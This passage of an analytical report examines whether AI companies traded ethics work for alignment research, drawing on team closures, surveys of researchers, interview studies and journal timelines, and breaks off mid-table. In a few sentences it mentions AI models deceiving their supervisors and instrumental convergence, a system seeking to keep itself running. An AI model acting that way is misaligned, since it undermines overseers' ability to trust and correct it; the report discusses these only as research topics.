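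When a company closes an ethics team, it can be unclear how much its ethics staff has shrunk, as Microsoft's case shows. According to *Platformer*, a technology newsletter, Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. The company moved most of them to other teams in October 2022, then laid off the remaining seven or so when it closed the team in March 2023. Microsoft kept its separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people responsible for applying its AI principles.

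The loss may still have been larger than seven jobs. The ethics and society team had helped designers apply general principles to particular products. Staff who move to a product team may keep doing this work with more influence over what the company releases, or they may gradually lose the time and independence to raise objections. A headcount doesn't show which of these happened. The same is true of Meta, which broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products.

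By then OpenAI had created the best-known alignment team, Superalignment. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 with the goal of working out within four years how to align systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that point. In May 2024, after both leaders resigned, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20%.

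In October 2024, OpenAI also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small team concerned with the company's stated aim of benefiting humanity, and reassigned its members. Neither was a technical alignment research group, so their closures are weak evidence of how many people at OpenAI did that research. Olson's count of about 200 safety staff at OpenAI came a month after the second closure.

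Companies can also move staff to this kind of work without creating a new team. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, equal to about 40% of the safety staff Olson had counted at four companies. Security and reliability are mostly outside alignment, and privacy often counts as part of responsible AI, so the move is evidence of more attention to protecting systems and users, but little evidence of the balance between alignment and ethics.

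Meta, Twitter and Microsoft made the best-known cuts to ethics teams, but none of them is known for replacing its ethics staff with an alignment team. The cuts came shortly before OpenAI announced Superalignment, which helps explain why people believe that companies gave up ethics for alignment. The change was partly in which companies people were watching. OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded with long-term safety as a central concern, became much more prominent after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

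People who leave a company often continue their research elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic to lead alignment research, so his work stayed in industry. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when a dispute over a paper on language models ended her employment. She then founded DAIR, one of the non-profits that Humanity AI now supports. Google lost both leaders of the ethical AI team within a few months, but it remains the largest institutional contributor to fairness research in the study described earlier.

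## What researchers say in surveys

Surveys provide little evidence that AI researchers in companies and universities worry about different things. No survey seems to have tested this part of the first claim by comparing how the two groups rank alignment against ethics. Surveys provide more information about which harms researchers as a whole take seriously, though the answers depend heavily on who was asked and how the questions were worded.

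### Who answered

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) because nobody understood the researchers' attitudes to these subjects well. Four later surveys are recent enough to be relevant to the claim.

The largest survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. The team identified 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a random sample of 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or the public sector.

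AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes the method and main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

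The other two surveys are much smaller. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) wrote mostly to NeurIPS authors, but also to about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and researchers from an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) wanted to rank technical research topics and mainly invited researchers who had published on them.

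| Survey | People invited | Number invited | Answers analysed | Analysed as a share of invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| AI Impacts | Authors at six leading venues | 19,874 | 1,580 | 8.0% |
| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 1,090 | 111 | 10.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Mostly authors on the listed topics | 515 | 53 | 10.3% |

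O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate, but that counts everyone who started the survey. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

Low response rates matter if the people who reply differ from those who don't, and there are reasons to think they may here. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies now publish less at the venues it used. The first claim is mainly about these companies' staff.

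Ethics specialists are probably missing too. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts' previous survey had left out the ethics conferences FAccT and AIES. The fourth survey also left them out. Including them would hardly change the overall averages, since they publish only a small fraction of all AI papers, but it would matter a great deal for comparing ethics researchers with safety researchers. Mitchell had ignored her own invitation to take part. She suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply.

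An extreme case shows how much self-selection can matter. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, surveyed before it began, gave a median chance of about 50% that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The question was adapted from AI Impacts. The median among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%. The surveys also differed in wording, answer format and date, but people who choose to attend an event on existential risk are unlikely to be typical.

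### What worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Bias accounted for 4.5%, alignment and control for 4.0%, and existential risk for 3.4%.

In these figures, ethics is either slightly ahead of safety or well behind it, depending on how the concerns are grouped. Bias, privacy, inequality and general ethical concerns add up to about 15%. Alignment and control, existential risk, advanced AI and unspecified safety fears add up to about 11%. Both sums are approximate because one answer could fall into up to three categories. The broad definition of AI safety also includes malicious use, which would raise the safety total to about 22%. Moving misinformation into ethics would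 then put ethics ahead again.

When respondents chose from a list of possible harms instead, they most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They were optimistic overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and were especially hopeful about education and work. The team's first report on the survey, *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), also found that researchers want AI to reflect human values but pay little attention to social science.

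In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. This may not reflect support for alignment in particular, since respondents were more worried about other risks. Portfolio reports that 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were this concerned about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, authoritarian control of populations, and growing inequality. Only 46% were this concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario most closely related to alignment.

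Ratings like these do not require respondents to choose between problems. AI Impacts reports that in the 2023 survey, for each of eleven scenarios, at least a third of participants had substantial or extreme concern. Research time and money are limited, so ratings of concern are poor evidence of what a researcher would give up to work on a problem.

The two large surveys' results on existential risk are compatible, though they seem to disagree. Only 3.4% of the UCL respondents named it as their main worry, while 51% of those who answered AI Impacts' questions put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. Someone can think there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe this century and still name fake news as their main worry. The median answer to AI Impacts' general question was 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported a median of 5%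 from the previous survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers the title question of the summary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". That goes too far, since the survey question allowed only one main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues have a better case when they object that AI Impacts gives respondents a scenario and asks for a probability, which leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that four versions of its question gave similar answers. This shows that the exact phrasing of an extinction question matters little, but it doesn't show how often researchers would raise extinction without a prompt.

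Neither team is neutral. AI Impacts has long been interested in existential risk, and the UCL project received money from Responsible AI UK, which leans towards ethics.

Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the UCL survey also came before reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Newer evidence is limited but similar. In October 2026, the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people who, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, had published or contributed to AI research. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years and 28.2% named economic and political effects such as the concentration of power, both ahead of alignment problems.

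### Differences between companies and universities

O'Donovan and colleagues come closest to testing whether the two sectors have different worries. Researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to mention hype (7% against 4%) and jobs (9% against 7%), and less likely to mention the environment (0% against 2%). They give no figures by sector for bias or for alignment and control. The team tested the written answers by sector and describe several differences, so any gap on these two subjects may have been too small to report, but they do not say so.

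The test would probably have detected a large gap between university and company researchers. If 600 to 850 of the 3,718 answers came from companies, a difference of about two percentage points would usually be statistically significant. For example, if 5% of university researchers and 2% of company researchers had named bias, the test would very likely have detected the difference.

A fair comparison would also have to allow for gender, because 8% of women named bias and only 4% of men did. Suppose women made up 30% of university researchers and 10% of company researchers. Bias would then come up in 5.2% of university answers and 4.4% of company answers, even if employers had no influence on anyone's opinion.

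The sectors were also close on other questions. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought that AI companies should train only on material whose creators had explicitly permitted it. However, industry researchers agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

If opinions really are this similar, the contrast that Strauss and colleagues found between company and university papers needs another explanation, such as what employers fund and allow their staff to publish. The evidence is too weak to settle whether opinions are this similar. The UCL respondents in industry were people who post preprints, so they may differ from colleagues whose work stays internal. Researchers also don't always study what worries them, and someone concerned about misinformation may work on making image models faster.

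Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers, but they chose the sample by field, so the survey doesn't show how industry and academia each divide their attention between the two fields.

### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

Field reported answers by group. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The table gives each group's average rating for five of the statements, some shortened.

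| Statement | All who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry engineers and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
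| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

("Human-level AI" here stands for Field's stricter definition, systems better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

Safety researchers' answers differ considerably from everyone else's, while academics and industry staff answer similarly. The groups are very small, though. The percentages Field reports for each occupation fit a total of 86 people better than 111, which would mean 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers. The averages also support this, since those for industry are all multiples of one fourteenth and those for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh. With 14 people in industry, a difference from academics of less than about 0.7 could easily be chance, and every such difference in the table is smaller than that.

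Field's study counted respondents who chose "AI safety researcher" separately from academics and industry employees. An alignment researcher at Anthropic and one at Berkeley would both be in the safety group, so the comparison of sectors leaves out the people the first claim describes. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship that supported the study, and they may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

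Field also asked how familiar respondents were with four ideas from alignment research. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight and 63% for instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as keeping themselves running. It was 77% for coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. Academics were slightly less familiar than the whole sample with each idea except the alignment problem.

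The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it fairly well or better, and at least 37% knew a little about it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialist terms outside alignment. For instance, 43% knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory.

People who knew the alignment terms were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is just as plausible that being worried gives people more reason to read about alignment.

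Field's own experiment gives little support to the first explanation, that a lack of information is the main obstacle. Respondents read a short text, either an ordinary news article or one of three warnings about AI or other technologies, and then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

### How the list of topics shapes a ranking

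O'Brien and colleagues gave experts a list of 105 research topics in 20 categories and asked them to rate only those they knew. The experts scored these topics for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. The researchers then multiplied each topic's two average scores to measure its promise, with a maximum of 25.

The highest-scoring topics were the study of how abilities emerge as models grow (21.25), tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), and tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19). These scores don't show that experts prefer these subjects to fairness, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and sociotechnical research, which includes much of AI ethics. For example, an expert who thought $10 million would be best spent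 helping rejected borrowers challenge a lender's decision had no matching topic to choose.

The choice of respondents adds to the effect. The team first invited researchers whose papers served as examples for each topic, then looked for other specialists. Respondents therefore rated their own specialities, and 52 of the 53 found at least one topic both important and tractable. This is a weaker endorsement than it seems, because people seldom spend years on a subject they consider hopeless.

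A single rating could also change the order of the topics. The top-ranked topic has a perfect importance score of 5, but that score comes from three people. If one of them had given it a 4, its promise score would have dropped to 19.83 and it would have fallen to third place. O'Brien and colleagues advise treating the results only as a general indication of priorities.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked 272 experts about a broader list of 24 risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy, and got different results. It used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the risks that experts most often placed among their top three were weapons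 and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

If the experts had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top-ranked risk got only about twice the share expected by chance. Discrimination was on the list but did not reach the top five. But the panel's members specialise in AI risk assessment, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), and they may judge these risks differently from people who study fairness.

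### What respondents take "safety" to mean

Field asked respondents whether they agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time," and 17% did. The statement does not define safety work, although most of the survey is about very advanced AI. One respondent might audit lending models that give women lower credit limits, and another might test whether chatbots deceive their users. Both could strongly disagree with the statement because they think their own work is worth doing. Supporters of alignment and supporters of ethics could therefore both cite the low level of agreement as evidence for their side.

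Even a more precisely worded question can leave it unclear whether respondents are thinking of ethics or alignment. O'Brien and colleagues asked whether solving a topic's main problems "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm", which they defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. If lenders across a large country wrongly refused women $10 billion of credit, the damage could reach the second threshold. Two experts might therefore give better methods for evaluating models the same high score, one because they would expose discrimination and the other because they would expose deception. The ICML conference listing keeps *Expert Survey* in the title but changes the original report's "reliability and security" to "safety and security". The 53 experts and 105 topics are the same, but a reader who sees only the new title could easily mistake the results for a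 ranking of all safety research.

The word "catastrophic" is also unclear. One of Field's respondents thought the main misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI rather than from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate", such as growing inequality. The Delphi study counted a million deaths as catastrophic, but also severe damage to democracy or privacy. Some of the 77% who want technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophic risks may have had harms like these in mind.

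Definitions can greatly change answers, even when the subject seems the same. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap.

### Letters and public statements

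AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few employees of the leading companies to show their opinions, but they have expressed them in other ways. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", about three times the number of full-time safety staff Olson counted at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Unless most signatories worked at other companies, concern at these four extends well beyond their safety teams.

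The signatories volunteered, so the letter cannot show what a typical employee thinks. People who disagreed had no opposing letter to sign, and others may have shared the concern but not signed because they feared for their jobs.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a similar problem with videos released by the non-profit Palisade Research, in which twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic discuss the dangers of AI. Palisade found the speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. One speaker, Geoffrey Irving, whose new organisation received Coefficient's largest safety grant, puts the chance of human extinction at about one half. The median in AI Impacts' survey was 10%, for a set of outcomes broader than extinction.

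Neither the letter nor the videos show how these employees weigh alignment against ethics. Someone who signed a letter about the pace of AI development could be just as worried about biased lending, and nobody seems to have asked the signatories about both.

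## What interviews and workplace studies show

Interviews suggest that companies do more ethics work than they publish, but often give it lower priority when it would delay a product. They also give some of the reasons why university researchers choose one subject over another. Interviewers can ask why someone dropped a project or kept a result private, which a count of papers cannot show. However, interview samples are small and include only people who were willing to talk. No interview study seems to have compared companies' alignment staff with their ethics staff, so explanations of a split between companies and universities still depend partly on inference.

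### Ethics work inside companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. The researchers also told participants that they were interested in organisational barriers, which probably encouraged people to talk about what had gone wrong.

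Interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly. What they lacked was authority, and they described three recurring obstacles:

- Product launches came first. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were expensive.
- Companies rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue and monthly users. One intern's team had to prove that a company would lose more money by ignoring a harm than by acting on it, and he never saw anyone produce such proof.
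- Frequent reorganisations broke up working relationships. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Suppose an ethics specialist at a lender discovers, two weeks before launch, that a new model gives women lower credit limits than men with the same qualifications. Fixing it would take a month. The product manager can estimate the revenue lost to the delay, but nobody can reliably estimate the harm avoided. Unless a company rule lets the specialist stop the launch, she has to persuade the manager to delay it.

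Some interviewees avoided mentioning ethics explicitly when they tried to persuade teams. One rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Keyword searches and counts of ethics staff can miss work presented this way, even when its purpose is to reduce bias.

Some interviewees also felt that they were at personal risk. One man had started the ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to raise the alarm about a faulty product without any protection.

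In *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) asked what had persuaded companies to spend more on responsible AI. They interviewed 16 people from 13 companies in industries such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad publicity, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. Ten said responsible AI still came second to a useful product and financial success.

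Publicity and the law can also discourage companies from doing this work or talking about it. One interviewee's company worked on responsible AI but kept quiet about it because it feared that critics would find its efforts inadequate. Another interviewee said that even a weak lawsuit is a threat, since the company may have to hand over embarrassing documents. Privacy rules can stop a company from collecting the data on gender or race that it needs to detect bias. One practitioner collected people's pronouns instead of their gender to avoid this problem.

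Several people told Wang and colleagues that their companies saw responsible AI as a way to stand out from larger rivals that had cut their ethics teams. Building a reputation for responsibility was also cheaper than competing on generative AI. One interviewee doubted that competing on responsibility achieves much, because nobody agrees on how much is enough and a company can easily claim to be responsible.

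### What has changed since 2019

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and the interviews on corporate priorities both date from 2022 and 2023. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in companies, over a longer period. The number of these studies published each year rose from 2 in 2019 to 49 in 2024, and another 21 had been published in 2025 when the search ended that August.

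Of the studies in the review, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys were used in 28 and workshops in 26, and some studies combined methods. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments. Almost everything known about ethics work in companies therefore comes from what practitioners say about it.

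University researchers took part in 87% of the studies and company researchers in about 20%, so at least 7% had authors from both. These figures show who studies company practice, not who does the ethics work. If a professor interviews a bank's staff about how they test for bias, the paper counts as academic research even though the testing took place in a company.

Most of the obstacles Ali and colleagues described appear throughout the review. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still describe short deadlines and too few staff, and many papers mention managers who object when ethics work would delay a launch. Burnout and insecure jobs are common too. Start-ups have even less time and money for the work than large companies. Frequent reorganisations are not among the main barriers in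 the review, so they may be a less widespread problem.

The review also supports much of what Wang and colleagues found about motives. In many studies, practitioners persuaded managers by making the work easier, pointing to profit and reputation, showing that customers wanted it, or citing current and expected laws. The two earlier studies meet the review's criteria and are probably among its 161 studies, but they could account for only a tiny part of this pattern.

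The figure of 120 papers does not mean that three quarters of companies neglect ethics, because several studies may have drawn on staff at the same few companies, and researchers who expect to find barriers tend to ask about them. The review team also has close ties to its subject. Five of its nine members work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies of the kind they were reviewing.

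Most clearly, ethics work has become more organised. In studies published before 2023, fairness testing usually depended on a committed individual or followed a public scandal. Later studies describe regular procedures, internal audits and jobs devoted to responsible AI. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards staff performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint that companies reward only what they can measure.

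Some of this apparent progress could come from differences in whom researchers interviewed. Vaast avoided that problem by speaking to the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important. However, growing awareness did not always bring more skill. More than 120 papers in the review report that practitioners lack the knowledge or training to do the work well, and some practitioners misread the results of the fairness tools they use.

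Given these findings, it is risky to infer a decline in ethics work from a decline in papers. Strauss and colleagues found that bias received less attention in company papers on generative AI over roughly the same years that, according to other studies, companies made fairness testing more routine. Both trends could be real if the work moved from research groups to product teams, which seldom publish.

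But the two kinds of evidence come largely from different companies. Most of the 161 studies cover older kinds of AI, such as models that score loan applicants, and the review team calls for more research on generative AI and on laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Ethics work may be growing at banks while shrinking at the companies that publish the best-known alignment papers.

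### What steers university researchers

Bo and colleagues studied why safety and ethics researchers so rarely run studies with human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly from attendees of the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. Among the survey respondents, 66 (70.9%) worked in academia, 18 at non-profits, 7 in companies and 2 in government. The interviewees were 14 academics, two people from non-profits and one from a company. The results are therefore useful for understanding academics but provide very little evidence about industry.

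The survey grouped people by their main approach. Thirty-two were technical researchers, whose work includes alignment, interpretability and model evaluation, and 26 were sociotechnical researchers, who study subjects such as fairness and how people use AI. Another 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy or ethical theory. The technical group corresponds only roughly to alignment researchers, since it could also include someone who tests models for bias.

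Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the sociotechnical and governance groups did, but 77 of the 93 respondents (83%) identified with more than one area. Researchers can identify with two fields and still write mostly with people trained in one, which may be why co-authorship networks show a division even though many researchers reject a strict choice between safety and ethics.

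Respondents rated the risk of four scenarios: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, biased decisions in areas such as hiring, and human extinction. Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between disciplines in these ratings, although governance researchers expected the harms sooner. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result suggests that training and resources may influence what researchers study as much as their beliefs do.

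Respondents often cited limited resources as an obstacle to research with human participants, rating lack of time at 2.6 and lack of funding at 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 4. One academic had to abandon a $300,000 study after losing a grant. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Both figures come from individuals, but even a tenth of this 300-fold difference would push researchers towards benchmarks.

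Advisers and concerns about prestige can both steer researchers away from social questions. A doctoral student said their adviser cared only about better benchmark scores and reaching human-level AI, so the student planned to fit social questions into a thesis that looked like ordinary AI research. Another student's mentors opposed studies with human participants. A theoretical researcher feared that colleagues would dismiss such studies as "'woman' research".

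Survey respondents rated concerns about careers and publication much lower, at about 1 out of 4, so these pressures may be severe for a few people without being widespread. They also depend more on a researcher's methods than on the subject. An ethics researcher who tests public datasets for bias may face none of them, while an alignment researcher who studies how people supervise AI may face them all. These pressures probably affect ethics more, because ethics researchers more often conduct interviews and work with affected communities.

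One governance academic said of the conference that "the safety groups have money and presence". This fits the funding figures, but it is one person's impression of one event. The conference also counts slightly against the popular saying, because many academics attended and some participants still thought it was more about safety than ethics.

### How the safety community chooses its subjects

Forces outside a researcher's employer often shape safety research. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that people who worry about existential risk from AI form a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

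A hypothetical student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. She then takes a job building language models at a company and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. By then the community has influenced her choice of career and her idea of which problems matter. She could just as easily have taken those ideas into a doctoral programme or a government office.

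80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand in 2025. It attributes much of this growth to efforts to recruit and train people. 80,000 Hours is a careers organisation that does some of this recruiting, so it has an interest in that explanation, and the rapid progress of AI would presumably have attracted many people anyway.

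Funders and prominent companies can also make a topic popular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, which draws partly on interviews with researchers, gives the example of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes its popularity to Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, have written that demand from students and funders also drew university language researchers into the subject. In this case, interest spread from a company and its associated funders to universities, making the two sectors more alike.

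Speed and access to models draw some safety researchers away from universities. The head of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. People who expect human-level AI within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they need a company job to work on the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

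Company researchers may also avoid subjects they don't expect to be able to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that this influenced which projects people were willing to start. The account comes from one anonymous person at one company. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, although the article is critical of the community that Coefficient supports.

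### What could cause a split between the sectors

These accounts suggest six possible causes of a split. Some would make companies do less ethics research than universities, while others would only make them publish less of it.

If companies favour research that improves their products, they should publish most on alignment methods that make a chatbot more useful and least on ethics work that delays a launch. They should also neglect alignment research with no early commercial use. The company safety papers that Delaney and colleagues collected mostly fit this prediction, since many were on human feedback and none on AI control. The interpretability papers fit less well, because that research has fewer immediate uses. Jan Leike's complaint that OpenAI's alignment team struggled to get computing power suggests that alignment work can lose resources to products too.

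Companies that manage by numbers should prefer problems with a clear score, which would favor some problems over others within both ethics and alignment. A lender can measure the gap between men's and women's credit limits, but it has no simple score for whether an applicant received a fair hearing. In alignment, it is easier to record which of two answers people prefer than to find out whether a model is deceiving them. Academic computer scientists also like benchmarks that are easy to run, so if this explanation is right, their departments should resemble companies more than they resemble philosophy or law departments. A comparison of companies with academia would then depend heavily on which departments it included.

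Laws should lead companies to do more ethics work, particularly in regulated industries, while the fear of lawsuits should keep them from publishing it. The review of 161 studies offers some support for the first prediction, since privacy, which is backed by strong laws, came first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies have reason to keep evidence of bias private. Companies have less reason to hide a paper on how a future model might deceive its supervisors, because it is less useful in court. If this explanation is right, the difference between companies and universities is smaller than it appears from published papers.

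University researchers can usually publish a study that embarrasses a company, while the company's own staff may need permission. If this difference explains the divide, critical studies should come mainly from universities and non-profits, whatever their subject, and company papers should more often present a solution. Ethics research would look more academic because it often criticises products already in use, and embarrassing alignment results would also be missing from company publications. A former OpenAI researcher gave this explanation some support, telling Transformer that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Academics who depend on a company for money or access to its models may be less free than the explanation assumes.

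A company that promotes people for launching products is likely to lose ethics specialists to product teams, universities and non-profits. Interviewees told Wang and colleagues that many companies have only one responsible AI team, so someone who falls out with its manager cannot move to another one in the same company. Alignment researchers have more reason to join companies, since the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff is about five times a typical doctoral stipend in computer science. Both tendencies would widen the split between industry and academia over time. But university advisers who value technical results would narrow it by steering students away from ethics.

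If a shared community of forums, fellowships and funders determines what safety researchers study, they should choose similar subjects wherever they work. The main division would then be between safety and ethics, and the division between companies and universities would be weak. The network studies suggest this pattern, since academic and company authors within safety seem to mix more readily than safety and ethics authors do. Companies could still lean towards alignment, but mainly because they hired more people from the safety community.

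## How long philosophy journals take to respond to AI

Philosophers discussed GPT-3 on a blog two months after its release and in a specialist journal after five. An article in a generalist philosophy journal can easily take a year and a half. It is much less clear that this is slow by the standards of other disciplines. Journals cause only part of the delay, and philosophers have long been slow to take up new topics. A few, however, wrote about the central problems of alignment long before capable chatbots existed.

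### From idea to publication

An author first has to notice a development and write a paper about it. A journal editor then either rejects the paper without outside review (a desk rejection) or sends it to reviewers, who often ask for changes. After accepting the final version, the journal puts it online and later assigns it to an issue.

The Philosophy Journal Insight Project, or PJIP (2024), gathered journals' own statistics for 2023 on the steps that journals control. A desk rejection took 14 days on average, an external review 95 days, and publication after acceptance 91 days. No similar averages seem to exist for writing or revising a paper.

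Authors report longer waits. *Insights from the American Philosophical Association's Journal Surveys Project* (Blog of the APA, 2024) analyses 1,568 reports that authors submitted from 2019 to 2023. The average wait for a first verdict was 3.2 months, and 15% of authors waited more than six months. Journal averages ranged from 1.5 months at *Ergo* to 7 months at *Pacific Philosophical Quarterly*. *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)* (PJIP) gives an average of 3.7 months for *Philosophical Studies*, a generalist journal that has published several papers on AI safety.

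These reports probably exaggerate the typical wait. In PJIP's data, journals returned 45% of papers with comments. If those were the papers sent to external review, the average first verdict would take about 50 days, roughly half of what authors report. Part of the gap arises because 67% of authors' reports are about papers that received comments. With that proportion, PJIP's averages would give 68 days. The remaining difference of about a month could arise because the reports cover different journals, or because authors are more willing to report a long wait. The raw data also included an impossible review time of 2,911 months. Sam Andrews, who wrote the analysis and directs PJIP, trusts the reports for comparing journals but not for measuring exact times.

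The two kinds of data also differ on the time from acceptance to publication. Authors' reports on APA Journal Surveys average 6 months for the *European Journal of Philosophy*, 10.2 for the *Journal of Philosophy* and 12.3 for the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*. PJIP's average is three months. Some authors may be counting to the issue date rather than the online release.

The table follows an imaginary philosopher who starts a paper on the day ChatGPT comes out, 30 November 2022. She asks whether a chatbot that explains a loan refusal to a customer is really giving reasons.

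| Step | Time | Finished by | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the paper | 6 months | End of May 2023 | Assumed |
| Rejection by one journal | 3 months | End of August 2023 | Authors' reports |
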